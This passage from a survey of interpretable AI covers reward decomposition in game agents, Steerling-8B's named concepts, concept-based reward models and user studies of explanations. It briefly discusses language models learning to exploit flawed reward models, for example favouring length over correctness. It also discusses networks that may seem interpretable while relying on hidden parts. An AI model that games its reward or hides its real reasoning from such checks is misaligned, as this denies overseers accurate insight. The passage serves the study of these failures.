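SCoBots exposed the Pong shortcut because their concepts describe what is on the screen. Reward types would not have exposed it, because an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle can both correctly expect to win the next point.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that plays Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer protects carrots. The agent has separate Q-values for hitting the gopher and for filling holes in the ground. A heatmap for the "ground" value highlighted the scoreboard. The score changes as a result of filling a hole, so it can't be the reason filling one is worthwhile. Given the Pong result, however, a heatmap is weak evidence about what a network uses, and the paper doesn't report testing the agent with an altered scoreboard.

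The paper's main proposal, R-Mask, trains a mask for each part of the reward. Each mask selects features of the game state that are sufficient to predict its part, and additional losses keep the masks small and discourage overlap. In Gopher, the masks selected relevant objects, such as the farmer and the gopher. However, the version tested splits the total reward into parts on its own, and the researchers worked out afterwards what each part represented, so the parts are not annotation concepts.

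The researchers also checked how often the agent would choose the same action from the selected features as from the full state. It did so 85% of the time in Gopher and 66% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, so the masks left out something that affected the choice in about a third of the Ms. Pac-Man decisions. Ms. Pac-Man is harder because its rewards depend on one another, since Pac-Man can eat the ghosts only after eating an energy pill.

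A second version, Q-Mask, uses known reward types and computes the Q-values from the selected features alone, so its decisions depend only on what the masks select. In a small grid world where the researchers knew the relevant objects, Q-Mask identified them better than R-Mask did. It did less well in the Atari games, where its masks included irrelevant objects and it scored 19.8 on Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 27.9 for R-Mask.

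### Reward types named by a language model

These diagnoses all depend on dividing the reward sensibly. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, to do this by rewriting the reward function's code. A second copy of the model checks whether the new code does what the user asked. If the code crashes or fails this check, a third copy suggests corrections and the first tries again.

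The researchers tested the system on a controller for four connected water tanks. The model chose the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 sample questions when its instructions included a few examples. The researchers also measured how often it could write working code for alternative control policies, but they did not measure the accuracy of its reward splits. The tank reward was an easy case because its formula already consists of three terms, two for the water levels in two of the tanks and one for abrupt changes to the pumps.

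Comparing total rewards before and after the rewrite wouldn't catch swapped names. If the model had labelled the error in tank 1 as "tank 2", the total would still be correct. A programmer could catch this by setting tank 2 to its target level and checking that the "tank 2" penalty is zero.

Similar checks are useful when a language model only puts the values into words. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, gave ChatGPT the component Q-values of a robot arm that picks up coloured cubes. In the paper's example, the chosen cube scores 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, and an alternative scores 0.577 and 0.426. The differences are −0.02 and +0.09, but the prompt lists the second as −0.09. With that sign, the differences would together favour the other cube. Lu and colleagues caution that such explanations are only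 as reliable as what the agent has learned.

Unlike the other systems, *TalkToAgent* takes an agent that has already learned from the total reward, runs it forward in a simulator and adds up each reward component. The results could show that a controller neglects one tank, but they couldn't show faults such as the flat landing value or the positive crash values, which existed only in the agents' own predictions.

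## Evidence from language models and reward models with named concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, has more than 33,000 named quantities, compared with at most a few hundred in the systems described so far. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026 and published the technical details that June in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. All the measurements below come from the company, but outside researchers can repeat many of them because the weights are public.

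### How Steerling-8B scores a word

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most models write from left to right, but Steerling-8B fills in blanks within a block of 64 tokens, in any order, before moving to the next block. For each blank, 32 layers turn the surrounding text into a list of 4,096 numbers, called the hidden state. An ordinary model passes the hidden state straight to an output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The model is more likely to choose tokens with higher scores.

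Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

- k comes from the supervised concepts. A small network estimates how active each of 33,732 labelled concepts is, from 0 to 1. Each concept also has a direction, which is its own learned list of 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies each direction by the concept's activity and adds up the results.
- u comes from 101,196 discovered concepts, which work in the same way but have no labels.
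- ε is the residual, meaning whatever is left of h after subtracting k and u.

The output layer is linear, so the score of a token y is the sum of three terms:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

Here W_y is the output layer's list of weights for that token. The first term splits into one contribution per concept. For example, if the concept "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" would add 4 to the score of "lease" at full activity, it adds 2 at an activity of 0.5. The contributions add up exactly, without the numerical approximation that the ESP agents needed. In the final model, at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts contribute to each token.

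Only the supervised concepts are annotation concepts, because the discovered ones get their names after training, from the tokens whose scores they raise most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists examples such as British spellings, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. The discovered concepts mostly scored around 0.20 to 0.30 on the company's own measure of coherence, and the supervised ones around 0.35 to 0.45.

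### Labels for more than a trillion tokens

People could not label a training set of this size by hand, so Guide Labs built a pipeline called Atlas:

1. It splits 6.6 million sampled documents into 44 million short passages. An existing language model, Mistral Small, gives each passage 10 to 15 tags on average, which produces about 14 million different tags.
2. It groups the tags into 80,000 clusters and discards about 17,000 that don't hang together. Mistral Small names the rest, and the pipeline merges near-duplicates.
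3. It trains a smaller model to predict the resulting concepts from text, and this model labels about 11 billion passages.

The company added about 126 labels from fixed lists, mainly for tone and references to demographic groups. The names existed before Steerling-8B's training began, but a language model generated nearly all of them.

Mistral Small also rated the labels, on a scale where 2 means that a concept is weakly present in a passage and 3 that it is moderately present. The tags from the first step averaged 3.62. The labels predicted in the third step, the kind that Steerling-8B learned from, averaged only 2.94 on new passages. On small samples from the first two steps, people's ratings were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small's, so the model probably did not overrate the labels. A unit that reproduced the third-step labels perfectly would still sometimes be active on passages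 that have little to do with its name.

Guide Labs also tested the names by showing nine annotators lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and called 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. In a second round, annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for the names of similar but wrong concepts. This is good evidence that the names fit the labelled text, but the study did not examine the units inside Steerling-8B.

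### Training the concept units

The training adds three losses to the usual one for predicting tokens.

The concept loss compares the supervised units with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where, so the model first combines its estimates k_t for the individual tokens into a probability for the whole passage:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

One token with high activity is enough to make P high, but so are many tokens with low activity. If the unit's activity is only 0.01 on each of 150 tokens, P is 0.78. The labels therefore only loosely constrain which words activate a concept.

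The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to capture the information in the hidden state that the correct supervised concepts leave out. The independence loss penalizes correlations between the supervised and discovered parts. Like the similar penalty in the robot tag experiments, it detects only linear relationships.

To guard against leakage, Guide Labs also gave the output layer the labelled concepts early in training instead of the model's own estimates, as Koh and colleagues did in their independent training. Training then gradually switched to the estimates, using them half of the time at first and all of the time by the end.

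A test on a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion weights, shows why the timing matters. When the researchers removed the labelled concepts completely during the first stage of training, the model predicted text just as well, but its concepts matched their names less well. Mistral Small rated the match between each concept's name and the tokens that the concept boosted most. The rating stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when labels still replaced half of the estimates.

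### What the concepts cost in performance

Strict bottlenecks made bird classifiers less accurate, so language models with built-in concepts might lose some performance too. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, called this loss a "fixed tax", meaning that it is small and doesn't grow with the model. The June report tested this by comparing small models with and without concepts, using both left-to-right and blank-filling models. The models with concepts did slightly worse at each level of computing power, and the gap did not widen as computing power increased.

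This result is less certain for large models for two reasons. The small models with concepts covered only a 30-fold range of computing power, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest group of them. The concept list also had the same length in every model, so it accounted for about 89% of the weights in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. This put the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks with size, which could hide another disadvantage that grows with size.

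The forecasts from the small models were fairly close. Steerling-8B reached a loss of 2.72, against a forecast of 2.61. It averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. LLaMA 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta trained with about twice as much compute, averaged 48.2%, while LLaDA 8B, another blank-filling model trained with about twice as much compute, averaged 61.8%. These models also differ in data and training, so only a comparison with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without concepts could show how much the concepts reduce performance.

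### Does the real work happen elsewhere?

The concept loss rewards units for matching labels. A large network could match them with a small fraction of its units and generate text using other parts, so that it looks interpretable even though the named concepts have very little effect on the text. Training on the labels also removes a useful check. A unit that tracks a human concept is evidence about how a network works if nobody trained the network to have such a unit, but if training rewarded the match, researchers would expect to find it whether or not the network relies on the concept.

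Steerling-8B matches its labels well. In February, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reported an AUC of 96.2%, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a case where the concept is present than to one where it is absent. But the model has so many concepts that, if the same rate held within a single passage, about 1,280 absent concepts would on average outrank one that was present. Accuracy also doesn't answer the objection, since a side output can be accurate.

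The company replies that the concepts affect the output through a linear path. Unlike a side output, concept activities feed directly into the token scores, so editing a concept changes the model's output by a known amount.

The exact sum is weaker evidence than it seems, because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. The three parts therefore always add up to the original hidden state, and the output layer receives exactly what it would receive without the split. If all 33,732 directions were replaced with random ones, the residual would change to offset the difference, and the contributions would still add up exactly. For the same reason, an edit to a concept affects the output only if the residual keeps its old value. Recalculating the residual would cancel the edit.

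If anything gives the concepts a real role, it is the training, which randomly switches off parts of the residual so that the model can't rely on it always being there. The rate is 10% in the main stage and 30% in a shorter second stage. Guide Labs measures the result by taking the absolute values of the three terms in a token's score and calculating the share that comes from k and u. This share averaged 87.6% in the final model.

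That figure combines supervised and discovered concepts. The company doesn't give the share for the supervised ones alone, so it's unclear how much of a prediction depends on concepts that were named in advance. There are three times as many discovered concepts as supervised ones, and their training leads them to capture whatever the labels miss.

The measure can also overstate the role of concepts, because it is based on one token's score rather than the difference between tokens' scores. Suppose a concept called "European capitals" adds 5 points to both "Paris" and "London", and the residual adds 1 point to "Paris" only. The concept's share of the score for "Paris" is 5/6, or 83%, but "Paris" scores higher than "London" only because of the residual. The reward difference explanations for game agents avoid this problem by subtracting one option's values from the other's, which cancels what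 they share. The same subtraction would work here, since the scores are sums.

Guide Labs has tested the residual more directly by removing it in two ways, with different results. Removing it from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the smaller model did clearly worse when it was trained without a residual from the start. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual and 25% for random guessing. The design that Ismail and colleagues had described six months earlier had no residual, but the company kept one because of this result.

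The two results are compatible. By the end of training, the discovered concepts may carry most of the information in the residual, so removing the residual does little harm. The finished model would then depend less on the residual without depending more on named concepts. Removing both the residual and the discovered concepts would show how well the model can predict from the supervised concepts alone.

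### Steering the text with a concept

Guide Labs also tests the concepts by steering. To make the model write about tenancy law, for example, a user adds a multiple of that concept's direction to the hidden states of the blank positions. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a February test of this method on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model scored how strongly the concept appeared in the text and how well the text read. The concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

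The June report adds a useful comparison with simply putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. The table shows scores averaged over 72 concepts, with both scales running from 0 to 2. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
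| After main training, concept in prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Final model, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did but produced much worse text. Even the final model's combined score was no better than that of the earlier model with an ordinary prompt. Before the second stage of training, steering also failed on many less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active however strongly the researchers steered.

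The second stage included four short phases of practice at being steered. One loss rewarded the model for activating the added concept, and another for producing words typical of it. In a separate comparison, adding this practice raised the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, but raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139. The directions could already steer text towards their concepts, and the practice mainly improved the quality of the steered text.

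These steering results are good evidence that many of the directions mean roughly what their names suggest. They are weaker evidence about whether the concepts matter in ordinary use, without steering. Steering also changes several layers before the concept units, so it doesn't just overwrite one unit. Ablating a concept on normal text, and comparing the effect with that of ablating an equally active concept, would more directly test whether the concept matters in ordinary use.

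Removing a concept by subtracting its full contribution can also raise the scores of unrelated words. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the scores of words such as "ISBN" and "Penguin" fell as intended, but the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, because the concept's direction had been lowering them. The company's solution is to subtract only the positive contributions. This works as a filter on the text, but the concept's full contribution still includes effects that its name doesn't suggest. Some overlap of this kind is unavoidable, because the model has more than 130,000 directions, and at most 4,096 directions can be completely independent in a list of 4,096 numbers.

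### The layers below the concepts

Even if every supervised concept matched its name exactly, the linear path would cover only the last step of the computation. The 32 layers before it determine which concepts are active, and the design does not require those layers to use named concepts.

An example from the June report shows the gap. A user asks an instruction-tuned version of the model whether to put all their savings into one stock. The model answers that this "is not an easy choice" and discusses risk and diversification. The five largest concept contributions are "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These describe the subject and style of the answer. Most of them would probably also be active if the model had recommended buying the stock, so they don't explain why it advised caution.

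This follows partly from the choice of concepts. Atlas labels passages by topic, while the reward types in earlier sections name things an agent is trying to gain or avoid, which are closer to reasons. A concept such as "the user could lose everything" might work better here, but someone would have to think of it and label examples of it.

Guide Labs describes its approach as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and does not claim to explain the whole model. It accepts that a unit named "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender. The company also uses integrated gradients to trace a concept's activity back to words in the prompt. This can show that "savings" mattered more than "should", but not how the model's layers processed the word.

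### Reward models with ten named concepts

Named concepts may be more useful in a reward model, the network that scores a language model's answers during training. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which one people prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model has learned to favour long answers over correct ones, the language model will learn to write long answers, and developers can't detect this from a single score. The unexplained swerve in the racing game is the same problem, except that here no program records why one answer deserved more points.

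*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* describes a Concept Bottleneck Reward Model, published in July 2025, which scores an answer in three steps:

1. An existing language model, LLaMA 2 7B, turns the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers.
2. A small network estimates ten concepts from this list: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. For each one it gives a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty.
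3. A second small network reads only the prompt and decides how much each concept should count. The reward is the weighted sum of the ten estimates.

The difference between the rewards of two answers determines the probability that people prefer the first:

p = σ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w₁₀Δ₁₀)

Here Δ is the difference between the answers on one concept, w is that concept's weight, and σ converts any number into a probability. Suppose the first answer is better on correctness by 0.8 and worse on readability by 0.5, with weights of 2 and 1, and the answers are equal on everything else. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, which gives a probability of 75%. The two terms, 1.6 and −0.5, are a reward difference explanation for this pair of answers.

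This design is much stricter than Steerling-8B's because it has no residual and no discovered concepts. A network without named parts sets the weights, but it takes only the prompt as input, so both answers get the same weights. If the answers have equal estimates on all ten concepts, the model can't prefer either. Leakage is still possible because the concept estimates take graded values and are trained partly to predict the preference.

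### Choosing which concept labels to buy

Asking a judge to compare every pair of answers on ten concepts is expensive. The researchers therefore let the model choose which labels to request, using the expected information gain:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

H is the entropy of a prediction, and the averages run over versions of the model that are all plausible given the labels so far. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative.) Suppose one version gives a 90% chance that the first answer is more honest and another gives 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each version's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, so the label is worth collecting. If both versions give 50%, the case is unclear but the gain is zero, because their predictions are the same and a label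 would probably reveal little about which version is right.

The researchers tested this on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each from a pool of 17 language models. Over five runs, choosing labels by information gain improved concept accuracy fastest. The next best method favoured concepts with a large influence on the reward. Choosing the concepts with the most uncertain estimates was little better than choosing at random. That fits the example above, since an estimate can be uncertain simply because the case is unclear.

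Every method predicted preferences with about the same accuracy. The researchers present this as a favorable result, because the concepts improved without making the predictions less accurate. It also raises a doubt, because all the information about the preference has to pass through the concept units, so better concepts might be expected to improve the predictions. One possible reason they didn't is that the units had already learned from the preference labels whatever they needed to predict preferences, whether or not it matched their names. Correcting individual concepts in the trained models would help to test this explanation.

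The test data also favoured the design. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers calculated each preference label as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts. This guaranteed that the list of concepts was complete and that a weighted sum was the right way to combine them. The results are evidence about how to spend a labelling budget, but testing whether ten concepts can account for what people prefer would require preferences from people.

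A further experiment replaced LLaMA 2 with LLaMA 3 8B, which had probably been trained on UltraFeedback. Its activations already correlated strongly with the concepts, and extra concept labels hardly helped. A developer who tested only on LLaMA 3 might wrongly conclude that concept labels aren't worth buying.

### ArmoRM and the reward-lens measurements

ArmoRM (2024), an earlier reward model that works similarly, scores each answer on 19 named objectives and uses a gating network to weight them based on the prompt. According to the paper on the ten-concept model, some of ArmoRM's concepts are redundant, its labels are spread unevenly across datasets, and its developers did not evaluate the individual concepts. The missing evaluation matters most here because a good overall score is only weak evidence that an output named "honesty", for example, measures honesty.

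*reward-lens* (Nadaf, April 2026) gives a partial view of ArmoRM's internals by comparing them with those of Skywork, a reward model of similar size that has a single unnamed score. Nadaf extracted six directions from each network by comparing its internal activity on contrasting texts, such as confident and less confident ones. He did not test ArmoRM's 19 named outputs. He measured how closely each direction lined up with the reward, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical, and how much the reward changed when he added the direction to the network's activity. For ArmoRM, he used the average of the 19 objectives as the reward direction, which leaves out the gating.

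| Direction | Skywork: alignment / effect | ArmoRM: alignment / effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 / +1.002 | 0.074 / +0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 / +0.911 | −0.052 / −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 / +0.847 | 0.080 / +0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 / +0.825 | 0.047 / +0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 / +0.766 | 0.062 / +0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 / +0.711 | 0.080 / +0.0063 |

The effects are about a hundred times smaller in ArmoRM, mostly because its rewards are on a smaller scale. On pairs of answers that differ in helpfulness, the typical gap in reward is 6.4 points for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. Adding the helpfulness direction has an effect equal to 13% of this gap in Skywork and 10% in ArmoRM. The alignments, which don't depend on scale, are also lower in ArmoRM. This could be because its reward is spread over many qualities, as its designers intended, or because an average of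 19 objectives is a poor summary of a model that weights them differently for each prompt.

The directions may not represent the concepts they are named after. Hedging and confidence are near opposites, yet adding either direction raises the reward in both models, and in ArmoRM by the same amount. Perhaps both directions represent something else that the contrasting texts had in common, such as being well written. These post hoc concepts illustrate the problem that annotation concepts are meant to avoid. A direct test of ArmoRM's named outputs would compare each one with people's ratings of the quality it is named after, then change its weight to see which preferences flip.

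Nadaf's other main result is that the size of a network part's contribution to a reward model's score did not predict the effect of changing that part. The score, like a token's score in Steerling-8B, is a linear function of the final hidden state, so it splits exactly into contributions from the 64 main parts of the network, two in each of 32 layers. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effect of swapping each part's activity between a better and a worse answer. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, a part of the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but swapping it barely changed the score. Swapping a part of the first layer, whose contribution was unremarkable, changed the score by 30.31 points.

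The correlations come from only three pairs of answers per model, so their values are rough. The first layer's large effect is unsurprising, because every later layer builds on it. Steerling-8B's concept units come after the last layer, so no later layer can compensate for an edit, and each concept's contribution does predict the immediate effect of changing it. But the contributions don't show which earlier computations the answer depended on, and those computations mattered most in Nadaf's examples.

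## Experiments on whether named concepts help people

The developers who used named values to find faults in their agents knew those agents well and chose which cases to publish. Controlled experiments avoid both problems by randomly assigning people to see different explanations, or none, and then scoring how well each group understands the system or makes decisions with it. Researchers have run such experiments on reward types in games and concept bottlenecks in classifiers.

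### Reward bars in a strategy game

The Oregon State team tested reward types on 124 people at the university, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes this experiment briefly, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the full results.

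The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four quadrants, and at each decision it had to attack an object in one of them. It gained points for harming enemies and lost points when it or its allies were harmed. The agent had learned a separate Q-value for each of six reward types: damage to enemy forts, damage to friendly forts, damage to towns or cities, and the destruction of each.

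There were four groups. The first saw no explanation. The second saw saliency maps, which highlighted the objects that most affected the agent's values. The third saw reward bars, which showed the six component Q-values for every possible action. The fourth saw both.

Each participant worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they looked at the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and gave a reason. After answering, they saw the agent's choice and any explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions.

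The researchers scored these descriptions on four ideas worth 25 points each: the agent behaves consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer insights and deducted a few for mistakes.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 experiments). The published figures imply an average gap of about 23 points. Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars scored higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086). Only the combination was significantly better than no explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that reward bars are enough by themselves.

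The scoring probably favoured the reward bars. The tutorial described them as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", which comes close to stating one of the four ideas, that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars. Each idea was worth 25 points, so this one accounts for about 10 points of the average difference between people with and without bars. Those 36 people had learned a true fact about the agent's general goal, but it doesn't explain particular decisions.

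The bars may have most helped people with the least experience of strategy games. The correlation between this experience and the description score was 0.44 among people who saw no explanation, but almost zero among people who saw only the bars.

### Predicting the next move

No explanation consistently helped people predict what the agent would do, though a good description of an agent should. Each group did best at some decisions and worse at others, and no group improved during the session. At three decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with none predicted best.

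The reward bars did seem to help people predict one odd habit. The agent ignored enemy tanks whenever it could attack another enemy, even if a tank was threatening a friendly city. At one such decision, only 19 people correctly predicted its choice, and about two-thirds of them had seen reward bars. None of the six reward types covers damage to tanks, so the bars probably made it easier to see that the agent had little to gain from attacking one.

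At another decision, everyone who saw only reward bars predicted the agent's choice wrongly. The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of three similar forts. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people needed the saliency maps here to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

People who saw the reward bars often predicted a move by imagining which bars would be tallest. Those who saw only reward bars did this an average of 3.5 times over the 14 decisions, compared with once for those who saw only saliency maps. The group with only reward bars also mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group. The bars may have drawn their attention away from the game map, which held information they needed.

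Among people who saw an explanation, those with reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those with only saliency maps (p = 0.007). People with both bars and maps had the most to read, with 24 bars for each decision and five saliency maps for each bar. They ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. They also had more saliency maps than the group that saw only maps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of combining two explanations from the effect of seeing more maps.

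### The agent that feared harming its allies

The reward bars often wrongly showed large expected penalties for harming friendly units, even for actions that attacked an enemy. Yet the trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit if it had another option.

The cause was drSARSA, the learning rule whose values include the effects of random exploration. At the end of training, the agent still chose randomly 10% of the time, and some of those choices hit its allies. The finished agent's component Q-values still included the penalties for those hits. Anderson and colleagues call this the agent's "paranoia".

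Only eight participants described it, and all eight had seen reward bars. One wrote that the agent seemed afraid of meeting a map with four friendly forts, where it would have to harm its own side. The highest-scoring participant noticed that the agent gave a positive value to its own destruction, because staying alive would expose it to more of these penalties.

This is good evidence that named values can reveal a fault that is hard to see in behaviour. But 54 of the 62 people who saw the bars didn't mention the fault. Some may have noticed it without writing it down, since the final question asked how the agent worked, not what was wrong with its predictions. Even so, showing evidence of a fault doesn't ensure that people without training in AI will recognise it.

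### Working out what an agent wants

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) gave people a task better suited to reward bars. Participants had to work out agents' priorities, for example whether a driving agent favored speed over staying in the right-hand lane.

After exclusions, the study with a motorway game had 127 participants and the study with Ms. Pac-Man had 159. The motorway study used four agents trained with different rewards. One, the "Good Citizen", earned 8 points for driving in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. The Pac-Man study used three agents, one that prioritised normal pills, one that prioritised power pills and one that prioritised ghosts.

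Both studies used a two-by-two design. Participants either saw reward bars or didn't, and they saw either random moments from the agent's play or moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects situations where the choice of action makes a large difference to the Q-value. Participants without bars watched short videos of the moments, while those with bars saw still images, because the bars change at every step.

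For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent, and their score was the share of correct answers. Reward bars raised scores significantly in both games (p between 0.014 and 0.018 for the motorway, and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man and only when participants had no reward bars. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars did not significantly improve scores overall.

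The combination may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows how often people judged it correctly.

| Moments shown | Without reward bars | With reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

The gap between 44% and 55% is well within the margin of error, so the benefit of the bars is much clearer here than the benefit of choosing the moments carefully.

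Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have been "too suited" to this task, because they display almost exactly what participants were asked about. The Ms. Pac-Man test was also somewhat circular, because the researchers decided what each agent preferred partly by looking at its Q-values, which are the numbers in the bars. The motorway results are more convincing because the correct answers there came from the training rewards.

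Both studies used HRA, the learning rule that left the Cliffworld agent waiting beside the treasure. HRA's values can rank an agent's priorities correctly, but they don't reliably predict what the agent will collect. Participants didn't have to predict any actions, so the studies couldn't show whether the bars would have misled them about the agent's behaviour.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested an explanation that could expose such errors. Their method, COViz, runs the simulator twice from the same motorway situation, once starting with the agent's chosen action and once with its second choice. In both runs, the agent then follows its usual policy for several steps, and participants see the two outcomes together. Reward bars show the rewards the agent expects, so a person can compare them with what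 happens in the simulation. In two studies, people who saw both COViz and reward bars understood the agents' preferences better than people who saw only one of them.

### Concept bottlenecks as decision support

Many people will use a network to help them make their own decisions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether concept bottleneck models help people do this, with 705 participants after exclusions. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

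Each network used six named concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. The researchers trained each network's two parts independently, which limits leakage. Each participant judged ten items without learning whether the answers were right. The network was correct on eight of the ten, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%. The table shows the participants' accuracy with four kinds of support.

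| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Network's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw the concepts did significantly better than people without support, but not significantly better than people who saw only the network's answer. People who saw the concepts were also only two or three points more accurate than the network alone, so most of their gain over people without support could have come from following a network that was usually right.

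The concepts seem to have helped more when the network misjudged an email. In those cases, people who could see its concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer (p = 0.047). An explanation should help in such cases, since a wrong concept can alert people to a wrong answer. The same comparison for sparrows showed no significant difference.

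About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. In the sparrow study, leaving them out raised the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% of people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). But this removes less engaged people from only one group, so the groups are no longer comparable. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion didn't raise accuracy in the email study. This makes their interpretation more plausible but doesn't prove it, because extra effort may help more when the concepts are visible in a photograph.

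People mostly changed the concept values that needed changing. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the values that disagreed with the true label and 5% of those that agreed. With emails, the figures were 22% and 9%, and people were no more likely to judge an item correctly when they had changed its values.

Unclear names may explain part of this difference. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts, they agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows but only 74% for emails. The email concept "problem alert" also combined two labels from the original data, "fear" and "authority", under a new name. If people interpret a name differently from how the network learned to use it, a sensible correction can give the combining function the wrong value.

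The comparison with people without support is also less reliable in the sparrow study. The researchers excluded 38% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and two-thirds of those failures were in the group without support. To fill that group, they stopped assigning people completely at random after the first 400. They report that analyzing only those 400 gave the same results.

### Real people making the corrections

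A program corrected the concepts in Koh and colleagues' experiments, but Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people change them in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve dermatology specialists and trainees each diagnosed ten skin images, and 104 people without special expertise played Blackjack with advice from a network.

The specialists' changes generally made the concept values more accurate, but the network's diagnoses mostly didn't improve. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Specialists who made changes were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. The study had too few people to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Every specialist saw the concepts, so the study also can't show whether seeing them helped.

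In the Blackjack study, some players saw only a recommended move. Players who also saw the concepts, such as the total value of their cards, chose the correct move more often (p = 0.042). With an accurate network, they were correct 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the recommendation. But each of these groups had 13 people, and letting players change the concepts brought no significant further gain.

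Changing concepts made players agree with the network more often. They chose its recommended move 86.7% of the time when they had made changes and 77.1% when they hadn't. Furby and colleagues take agreement as a sign of trust and warn that this trust was sometimes misplaced, since agreement rose without a significant rise in accuracy.

The specialists who made no changes also seem to have trusted the network too much. They agreed with its diagnosis on 82% of the images, but it was right on only 70%, so they must have agreed with a wrong diagnosis on at least 12%.

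### A structured process for finding faults

The mixed results of the reward-bar experiment led the Oregon State team to change direction. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* how the team moved to agents that plan ahead, and then began to guide people through the explanations step by step. The team based this guidance on the After-Action Review, a debriefing method the US Army devised in the 1970s.

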